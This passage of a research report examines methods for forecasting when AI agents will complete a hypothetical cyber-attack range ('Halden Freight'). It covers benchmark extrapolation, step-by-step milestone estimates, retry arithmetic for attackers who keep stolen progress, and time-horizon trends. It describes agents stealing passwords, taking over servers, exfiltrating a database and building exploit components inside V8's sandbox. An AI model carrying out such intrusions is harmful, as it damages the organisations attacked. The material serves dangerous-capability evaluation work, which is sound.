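The least accurate method predicted Elo from compute, then benchmark scores from Elo. Elo predicted benchmark scores fairly well, with an error of 0.080 across all models, so the main problem was probably predicting Elo from compute. Elo reflects users' preferences, which depend partly on how a company trains its model to converse, and pretraining compute does not measure that training.

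The best figures make this backtest look more reassuring than it is. It included few frontier models, some of the test periods lasted only about two months, and none of the six benchmarks involved an agent.

Forecasts using date and the first component had the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used date and Elo for their real forecasts because nearly all models had an Elo rating. Some models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component, and companies no longer disclosed compute for most frontier models.

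They forecast performance on three agent tests, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which were introduced earlier, and RE-Bench. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. They ran 17 models on the first two tests with a simple scaffold that had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed 50 messages and two million tokens per attempt. For RE-Bench they used METR's scores for eight models.

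Better scaffolds raised scores substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold, while the best public system using the model solved 62.2%. The researchers therefore made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, one from their own runs and one that included the best published results.

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts were for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 82% on Cybench and 1.13 on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems.

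Two sets of SWE-bench Verified runs come close to the simple-scaffold condition. Both use mini-SWE-agent, an agent whose only tool is a command line. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the best models from before 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 76.4%. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the benchmark team's own run.

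| Test | Condition | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold | 54% | 76–77% | 22–23 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | Best scaffold | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | Little tuning | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 55% on Cybench with a simple scaffold, but there is no comparable published run against which to score it.

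The simple-scaffold forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by more than twice the typical error in the backtest. It was out of date within months, when a score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent was announced on the benchmark's website in July 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because the original limit of 50 messages would have lowered some of the later scores, though probably not by 22 points. Claude Opus 4.5 used about a million tokens per problem on average, half of what the original scaffold allowed.

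Much of the miss probably comes from changes in how companies trained their models. The forecast relied mostly on models from before companies trained them to reason at length, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this new approach could make their forecasts too low. Companies also trained models more directly to work as agents, so the models could now do some of what a good scaffold used to do. The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points between simple and best scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gap was about 4. This smaller gap explains how one forecast could be much too low while the other was too high. Some models still benefited from a better scaffold on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models scored 4 to 25 points higher with the company's own scaffold than with a plain command line.

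The forecast for the best scaffolds may have been too high because of faults in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have appeared in training data. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, which would explain why progress slowed at around 80%. Other analyses cited by Epoch AI put the share of faulty problems at only 5–10%. The best score recorded by Vals AI had still reached 97% by September 2026, so the faults were not a hard limit, though some of the later rise may reflect contamination rather than skill.

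Human forecasters also predicted scores that were too high. The median forecast from the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed was 88%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records a forecast of 85% for mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

Cybench matters most for Halden Freight, and the forecast of 66% for January was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The human forecasters did slightly worse, with a median of 62%. In August 2025, 66% would have looked too high. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks scores on dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 38% that month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% at the end of September. Three months later, the best score was 82%. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had tried hard to get good Cybench results out of models, so their data on the best scaffolds probably understated what was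 possible.

The forecast dates were also too late. Pimpale and colleagues expected models with the best scaffolds to score 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. According to AI World, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task on the first attempt. Pimpale and colleagues expected models with the simple scaffold to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, but ten models had passed that mark in Vals AI's runs by September 2026. Their best guess for a score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year earlier than the best guess. The interval included the right date, but at nearly eight years it was too wide to be much use for planning safeguards.

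### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues relied on Elo partly because the first component stops rising once models reach the top of the benchmarks behind it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by linking old and new benchmarks through the models that have taken both. They write the score of model m on benchmark b as

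score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how quickly scores rise. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers estimated all of these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

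The formula doesn't use dates or compute, but frontier capability rose almost linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which requires at least four benchmark scores per model.

Ho and colleagues tested the trend on later models by fitting it to data up to September 2024 and extending it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record in that year was a reasoning model, and the shift to reasoning models had also disrupted the forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues. The small error is encouraging because the researchers had chosen the least favourable starting date. They also found a break in the full series in early 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their break-detection method isn't reliable enough to serve as an alarm, because it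 also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

The index is of little use for forecasting success on a test that all models fail. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new cyber range. If α_b is 4, the range's difficulty is 0.97 units above that model's capability, and at 0.55 units a year the frontier will reach a 50% score in about 1.8 years. If α_b is 2, the gap is 1.95 units and reaching 50% will take about 3.5 years. A single low score isn't enough to determine which value of α_b is right. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a related reason: most models' scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve. If difficulty is overestimated, the forecast date for a dangerous ability will be too late.

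### The best score at a given level of compute

A typical score is the wrong target if a few well-trained models are much better than the rest. *Prescriptive Scaling* therefore estimates a capability boundary for each benchmark, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should exceed:

boundary = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the lowest value of the boundary, y₀ + L is the highest, and b can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute grows. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

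The researchers sorted thousands of open models into four periods, fitted the boundary to each period, and tested it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the average error in the share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. A boundary that was far too high would also pass this test, because even if every model fell below it, the share would be only 2 points too high. The researchers therefore used a second measure that penalises such errors. They tested only amounts of compute that occurred in both the fitting and testing periods, so the results don't show whether the boundary would hold for larger models.

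Mathematics was the main exception. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Among a further 2,400 open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, the best scores were still below the old boundaries on most tests, but not in maths.

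Hacking is probably more like maths than general knowledge in this respect. A program can check success at hacking and maths, so companies can train a model on many attempts without making it bigger. If so, a boundary fitted to last year's models would be too low for this year's. *Prescriptive Scaling* suggests refitting the boundary when too many new models exceed it, but by then some models already have the ability.

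### Whether one general factor governs hacking

All these forecasts assume that a model's skill at the task follows from its general ability. The 80% of variance explained by the first component supports this less than it seems to, because the figure depends on which models are in the sample. Ruan and colleagues included models from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, which differ far more in overall ability than frontier models do. If the spread along the first component were a third as wide and the other differences stayed the same, its share would fall from 80% to about 31%. A forecaster who wants to know which of several leading models will be the first to complete an attack is comparing models within this narrower range of ability.

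#### Special training

Targeted training can improve one skill while general scores fall. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B further on code, which added about a quarter to the compute. In the scores that Ruan and colleagues collected, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, while MMLU fell from 43.8% to 31.1% and HellaSwag from 77.7% to 60.8%. An evaluator who looked only at general ability would have forecast a lower programming score.

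Later models show milder versions of this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their index predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained 81% of the variation on average. That is good for a single number, but a model could still be much better at a particular skill than the index predicts. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better where specialisation is a problem.

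Cyber skills vary widely even among strong models. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists Grok-4.1 Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, at 39%, less than half the best score at the end of that year, though different test setups may explain some of the gap. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs, MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% in November 2026 at five cents per task, while Meta's Wonder led with 80.4% at $3.66 per task. Small, cheap models can come close to the best on a cyber test, so a low rank on a general index is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

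Progress in hacking can also come in steps that a smooth index would not show. Anthropic describes results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 test environments built around known software vulnerabilities. All the language models could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage, building the components of a working attack inside the sandbox that contains the browser engine V8. The index might have risen just as steadily before and after that change.

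#### Saturated benchmarks

The surrogate stops rising once models reach the maximum scores on its component benchmarks, even if later models are more capable. In the AgentBench formula, a model with perfect scores on all seven benchmarks has X = 0.46, so its forecast is 62%, the highest the formula can give. The matching formula for AgentBoard can go no higher than 59%.

Elo has no such ceiling, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes as companies release new ones. Ho and colleagues can add harder benchmarks to their scale, as long as enough models have taken both the old tests and the new ones. But developers and testers soon drop a saturated test. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models, and according to AI World, Anthropic called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.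 Each replacement starts with few scores, mostly low ones, so forecasters can't easily estimate its difficulty when they most need to.

#### Undisclosed compute

A forecaster needs compute figures to connect general ability to a company's next model. Outside estimates are of limited help, because the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimates from their three model families ranged from no fall at all to fiftyfold. A compute-based forecast that was accurate for last year's training methods could badly underestimate a model trained with this year's.

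Release dates are always public, and they predicted better than compute on both indirect routes in the backtest. A release date stands in for growth in compute, better algorithms and better training after pretraining, so a forecast based on it assumes that these will continue at their past combined rate. The forecast is the same whether or not a company has just trained a model on thousands of simulated attacks. It also lags behind what companies have internally, because they finish and use models before releasing them.

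The forecaster working on Halden Freight can allow for special training by adding a term to the formula of Ho and colleagues:

score = σ(α·(C + δ − D))

Here δ is how far the model's hacking skill runs ahead of its general capability. At 0.55 units a year, a δ of 0.3 would bring the forecast date forward by about six and a half months. The forecaster can estimate δ for existing models by measuring how far their scores on other cyber tests exceed those predicted from the index, then calculate the date for both the average and the largest δ. But even the largest past δ would be too small if a developer trained its next model on attacks more intensively than any before it.

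## Estimating a long task from its separate steps

The forecaster can use general capability scores to estimate when agents will be able to complete the Halden Freight attack, but the scores don't show where in the attack today's agents fail. To find out, an evaluator can start an agent partway through the range and test whether it completes the next part. The evaluator can test every part this way and multiply the success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole attack, even if no agent has ever done so.

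### The milestone method

The evaluator divides the task into milestones, which are steps that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator sets up the environment as if the agent had already completed all the earlier steps, and runs the agent many times. The estimate for the whole task is

P(task) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

where pᵢ is the success rate at step i for an agent that has completed the steps before it.

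Suppose the Halden Freight range has four steps: find an administrator's password, take over a file server, reach the customer database and copy it out. If an agent succeeds at them 50%, 20%, 10% and 80% of the time, multiplying these rates gives an estimated 0.8% chance of completing the whole range. At that rate, fifty attempts at the whole range would produce no successes about two times in three.

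Researchers at Google DeepMind used this method in 2024 to test whether models could, for example, acquire resources or set up their own infrastructure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one four-step task, "Implement paper". Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every step. The DeepMind team assumed beforehand that each step's success rate was independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They calculated a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task, analysed in the same way, would only have given a limit of about 1 in 12. Some of the difference comes from the starting assumptions, because the product of four such rates averages 1/16 before any testing.

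### How the estimates compared with real success rates

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) treat the milestone method as a Monte Carlo estimator, a way of estimating a probability from random trials. They ask whether its estimates are right on average and whether they vary less than estimates from repeating the whole task.

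It does vary less. With N runs at each step, the variance of the product is approximately

P² · Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (N·pᵢ)

compared with P(1 − P)/N for N runs of the whole task. They prove that the first is never larger than the second. In the Halden Freight example, 100 runs at each of the four steps would give an estimate of 0.8% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Matching that precision with whole attempts would take about 840 of them. Only 1% of whole attempts reach the fourth step, so they provide little information about it.

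To see whether the method was right on average, Højmark and colleagues built ten short tasks with two to eight steps each, such as fixing a program and using its output in a calculation. They ran GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each step, starting each later step from one of the model's own successful runs of the step before. They scored the whole-task runs both by strict scoring, which required every intermediate answer in the right order, and by outcome scoring, which checked only the final answer.

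| Task | Milestone estimate | Strict scoring | Outcome scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Work out who gave no gift | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow clues through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |

Under strict scoring, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task. Under outcome scoring, it fell outside on seven, and the estimate was too low every time. On two of the seven, the estimate missed by less than two percentage points, which could be chance with 100 runs. The other five misses are harder to attribute to chance. Outcome scoring is the right comparison for a safety forecast because a stolen database is harmful whether or not the thief followed the expected steps.

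The ten tasks are a poor match for the method's main use. Nine of them had success rates of at least 25% under outcome scoring, so an evaluator could have measured those rates directly. On the only task where success was rare, the milestone estimate was 30 times too low.

### Letting a human choose the next action

Some steps are so hard that an agent fails every run even from a prepared state. For these, the DeepMind team used a method called expert best-of-N. The model proposes N possible next actions, the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigned to them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems likely to help. If the expert picks the proposal ranked i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help and multiplies the estimated success rate by

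1 / (i(i + 1))

This halves the estimate at every action, even when the expert accepts the model's first choice. A model that makes 20 good choices in a row without help would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 proposals per action and three runs per task. It underestimated success on all ten. On a simple task that required repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. On the freon task, the model succeeded 91% of the time, and the estimate was 0.2%.

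Recalibrating the scores can't solve this. An evaluator could add trivial actions, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task until its total in bits matched a hard task's. The two tasks would then have the same score but very different success rates, so no formula could convert the score into the right rate for both. The method can still uncover rare behaviour, but its estimates should not go into a risk calculation.

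### Why multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer

Alternative routes make the estimate too low. The product covers only the expected route, but an agent might skip a step, do the steps in another order or find a method that the evaluator didn't think of. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the average success rate rose from 46% to 58% when attempts no longer had to give every intermediate answer in order. Larger tasks usually have more routes. For example, an intruder who finds a backup copy of the customer database doesn't need to break into the database server.

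*Imaging-101* (2026) shows that agents can complete a task after failing tests of its parts. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on problems in scientific imaging and scored the plan, the individual program modules and the finished result separately. The agents still solved three of the 22 problems on which both the plan and the modules were wrong. The published percentages imply 17 successes, of which 12 came despite a wrong plan, faulty modules or both. An estimate that required both a correct plan and correct modules would have missed those 12.

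Errors carried forward usually have the opposite effect. A prepared state is often cleaner than the one an agent leaves for itself, so tests that start there can make the agent look too capable. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, gave agents a seven-stage analysis of fruit-fly behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the Claude Code scaffold, reliably passed the final stage when it started from correct inputs, but failed it in all three trials of the full pipeline. When the researchers replaced the output of every earlier stage with correct data, its final-stage code passed in two of the three.

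Robots have a similar problem. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), skills that worked from prepared positions became unreliable after another skill had left the gripper or an object slightly out of place. Language models can also be affected by their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's history, it made more errors on later turns, even if the model was large. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents.

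Long tasks can also cause failures that don't appear in tests of single steps. In the full fly pipeline, agents built simpler solutions than they did for single stages, did less training, and made basic formatting errors. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on business workflows of increasing length. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54% on the longest workflows had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left, compared with 2.4% on the shortest.

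If the evaluator ends a step at the first error, the estimate can be too low because the agent might have recovered. How much this matters depends on whether the agent notices the error. Liu and colleagues found that after a failed check on a goal, agents met the goal within seven more checks 88% of the time on the shortest workflows and 73% on the longest. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) started 12 models from states containing mistakes that often give no sign that anything is wrong, such as a setting changed on the wrong phone line. The best model fully recovered only 16% of the time without help. Full recovery also required actions such as telling the user, which an attacker would not need to do. An agent can sometimes succeed without repairing the mistake, as happened in 40 of the 84 successful runs on one set of tasks.

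These errors don't reliably cancel out. On the program-modifying task, Højmark and colleagues estimated a success rate of 0.1% when they started the second step from the model's own solutions to the first, most of which were poor. They estimated 4.3% when they started it from a human-written solution. The true rate under strict scoring was 1%, so the first estimate was ten times too low and the second about four times too high.

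### What a failure costs the attacker

The product also doesn't account for what happens after a failed try. A failed exploit might alert the defenders, who then remove the intruder from the network, or it might have no consequences, so the attacker can try again from the same computer. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much the ability to retry matters. Suppose that a task has k steps, each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and the attacker can make B tries in total, counting each try at a single step.

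If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning (full reset), completion requires k successes in a row. There are about B places where such a run could start, so

P(completion) ≈ B·pᵏ

If the attacker keeps all progress (full retention), the k successes can come at any point among the B tries. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which tries succeed, so

P(completion) ≈ (Bp)ᵏ / k!

Attackers can also save their progress at some steps and not at others. The table gives the results for four steps, a 1% chance of success on each try, and 20 tries. The exact figures come from counting the possible sequences of successes and failures.

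| Effect of a failure | Formula | Approximate chance | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the beginning | B·p⁴ | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 in 5,900,000 |
| Back to the last save, with one save after step 2 | B²·p⁴ / 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 670,000 |
| No progress lost | (Bp)⁴ / 24 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

Keeping progress makes completion about 250 times as likely, although the agent is no better at any step. It also makes extra tries more useful, since doubling their number multiplies the chance of completion by about 16 under full retention but only by about 2 under full reset.

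The formulas are approximations for large B and small p. The first also requires B·pᵏ to be close to zero, and the second Bp. With B = 20 and p = 0.01, Bp is 0.2 and the second formula is 56% too high. With B = 50 and p = 0.1, it gives 26, when the true probability is about 0.75. An evaluator with numbers like these should calculate the chance of at least k successes in B tries directly from the binomial distribution.

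Halden Freight combines the two rules. Each attempt begins in a fresh copy of the network, so an agent keeps nothing from earlier attempts. Within an attempt, an agent whose exploit fails usually still controls the computers it has taken over, and can try again until its 50 million tokens run out. If the evaluator's test of a step allows such retries, p already includes them, so B should count only fresh starts.

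Software can also preserve an agent's progress. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes saving the agent's workspace and notes at each milestone and continuing from there, to collect complete solutions to tasks the agent struggles to finish in one attempt. An attacker can save stolen passwords, working exploits and the agent's notes, but can't take a snapshot of the victim's network.

### How much ten failures at each step can rule out

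Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries an attacker could make before a record with no successes, which they call a clean sheet, no longer supports a given limit on the risk. Their main example has the same numbers as the "Implement paper" result, with ten failures at each of four steps. They require 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion is at most 1%.

The record supports that claim for up to 185 tries under full reset, but only up to 10 under full retention, which is a quarter of the evaluator's 40 runs.

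The figures follow from the highest success rates compatible with the record. If all four steps are equally hard, 40 failures rule out rates above about 8.8% per step. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600, so the total risk stays small over many tries. But an attacker who keeps all progress needs only four successes across all the tries, and with 11 tries that chance is already above 1%. Showing that 185 tries are safe under full reset took a computer search that also covered unequal rates, while a simpler proof covers 169 tries.

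More testing helps much less if the attacker keeps progress. The table uses the simpler proof for full reset.

| Failures at each of the four steps | Tries covered under full reset | Tries covered under full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

An evaluator who makes 160 runs can therefore cover only 37 tries by an attacker who keeps progress. The result also depends heavily on how the evaluator divides the task. With ten failures at each of six steps instead of four, the number covered under full reset rises from 169 to 222,455. This gain is justified only if the attacker must pass all six steps and each remains hard whatever has happened before.

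All these figures assume that an agent is never more likely to pass a step in a real attack than it was from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their method doesn't test it. It has to hold after every possible history of earlier tries, not just on average. Suppose an agent finds a good plan in 10% of attacks and then passes both steps of a two-step task, but fails both steps in the other 90%. Each step has an average success rate of 10%, so multiplying the rates gives 1%, but the agent completes 10% of its attacks. An agent that learns from failed tries would also break the assumption. The calculation also excludes alternative routes, which were probably the largest source of error in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

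When some agents get partway through a task unaided, evaluators can check part of the assumption by comparing how those agents do at the next step with how agents placed there do. If the agents that got there unaided do better, the record of no successes supports fewer tries than the table suggests. Evaluators can't make this comparison for steps that no agent has reached unaided.

Højmark and colleagues recommend looking to other fields for better ways to estimate rare events. One such method is multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to a model's internal activations. The adapted method gave fewer estimates of zero than the methods it was compared with, but the paper is about rare model behaviour in general rather than long attacks.

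### When average progress predicts completion

Evaluators often report the average share of steps that an agent completes, which takes less work than testing each step from a prepared state. This average can be high even when agents rarely complete the whole task. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of hospital paperwork, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of whole tasks in its best setting. In *FACET* (2026), which uses command-line tasks, agents passed 89.4% of individual checks but passed every check in only 20.9% of runs. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that no published agent fully completed more than 3% of a set of research tasks, though some completed about 70% of the steps.

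A gap like this can arise even when no single step is blocking the agent. If an agent had to pass 14 equally hard, independent checks and passed each 89.4% of the time, it would pass them all in about 21% of runs, which is close to the FACET result. Average progress is a usable surrogate in that situation because completion rises predictably with it.

Estimating a long task from its steps worked well in *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on 1,148 simulated networks, each with three computers to break into in order. Average progress ranked the models in the same order as completion rate and was 9 to 10 percentage points higher for each model. The two steps after the first break-in were about equally hard for the best model, which got past each one 87% of the time.

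The table shows how one hard step changes this in a hypothetical ten-step task, where an agent can't skip a step and stops at its first failure.

| Agent | Success at each step | Average steps completed | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% at every step | 5.9 | 35% |
| B | 1% at step 8, 99% at the others | 6.8 | 0.9% |
| B after learning step 8 | 50% at step 8, 99% at the others | 8.1 | 46% |

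Agent B gets further than agent A on average but almost never finishes. When B learns the hard step, its average progress rises by only a fifth, but its completion rate becomes 50 times as high. Perfecting the nine easy steps instead would raise its completion rate only from 0.9% to 1%. A forecaster who tracked average progress would wrongly rank B above A at completing the task, and would then miss most of the rise in B's completion rate.

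The relationship between progress and completion can also change with the length of the task. Liu and colleagues found that among runs that met at least 80% of their goals, 92% completed the whole task on the shortest workflows, but only 66% did on the longest. In the finance workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol's average progress fell only from 94% to 86% between the shortest and the longest, while its completion rate fell from 67% to zero. An evaluator who estimated this relationship from short tasks would expect too many completions on long ones.

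Evaluators should identify hard steps by dividing the number of runs that pass each step by the number that reach it. Dividing by all runs would count runs that never reached a step as failures at that step. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing things from earlier in a task, but in most of the failures it had never obtained the thing it needed to reuse. If few runs reach a step, the evaluator has to test it from a prepared state, which introduces uncertainty.

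A forecaster should look for other weak steps before assuming that progress on the most obvious one will make the whole task feasible. In the fly pipeline, no agent passed the tracking stage, even when it was attempted on its own, so tracking looked like the bottleneck. But when Horstmann and colleagues supplied correct tracking data, agents still failed the final stage in all six trials.

For Halden Freight, average progress is a reasonable surrogate if the four steps are about equally hard, the agent has no obvious shortcut, and newer models improve at all four together. In the earlier example, the hardest step is reaching the database, with a 10% success rate. To get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of runs, the evaluator would divide them among the steps in proportion to √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ), which puts about 46% of them on the database step. That step's success rate also needs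 its own forecast, because doubling it would double the chance of completing the attack. Raising the final step's success rate from 80% to 100% would increase that chance by only a quarter.

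## Time-horizon forecasts and what happened on simulated cyber-attacks

Testing Halden Freight one step at a time requires preparing a network for every step. A forecaster who knows only how long the whole attack would take a human expert can use time horizons instead. If the attack would take an expert 20 hours, the forecaster predicts when agents will succeed at 20-hour tasks. AISI has estimated time horizons for hacking and has also run models through complete simulated attacks, so such forecasts can be compared with the results.

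### From human working time to a trend

METR's researchers introduced the method in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe four stages:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second choices to 30-hour projects. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length, t. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the time themselves.
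2. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure.
3. For each agent they fitted success = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. They fitted a straight line to log h against the release dates of the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time.

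The time horizon at 50% success rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

### What the 50% and 80% points imply for longer tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of fatal failure in every minute of human working time that a task contains. This constant hazard is the 20-step calculation again, with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h:

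success = 2^(−t/h)

Setting success to 0.8 gives the relation between the two horizons:

80% horizon = h·log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32·h

With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured it at between a sixth and a quarter. This difference matters a great deal for tasks well beyond the horizon. The table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

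| Length of task | Success, constant hazard | Success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the horizon | 87% | 80% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 36% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 23% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 12% |

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the gentler curve even if the hazard were constant within each task. Suppose that an agent's chance of success halves every 30 minutes on half of the tasks and every 8 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes, roughly 4.5 times its 80% horizon of about 20 minutes.

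Real agents do show this kind of mixture. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. The 12% in the table's last row could therefore mean that an agent reliably completes one long task in eight and never completes the rest. A forecaster can't tell from the horizon alone which kind of task Halden Freight is.

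### A steadier slope than level

In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates based on 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The new tasks changed the apparent speed of progress.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
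| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At the slowest of these rates, the time horizon grows about 5-fold in a year, and at the fastest, about 17-fold. Most of the change came from lower estimates for old models, such as a 57% drop for one version of GPT-4, and higher estimates for new models, such as a 55% rise for GPT-5.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for people who failed at a task and for times based on only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

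Forecasting a date requires the level of the trend as well as its slope. Changing the level by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves the date by about five months at 131 days per doubling. The slope could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

A tenfold increase in horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a trend that includes this flat stretch may overstate how quickly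 agents will progress to longer tasks.

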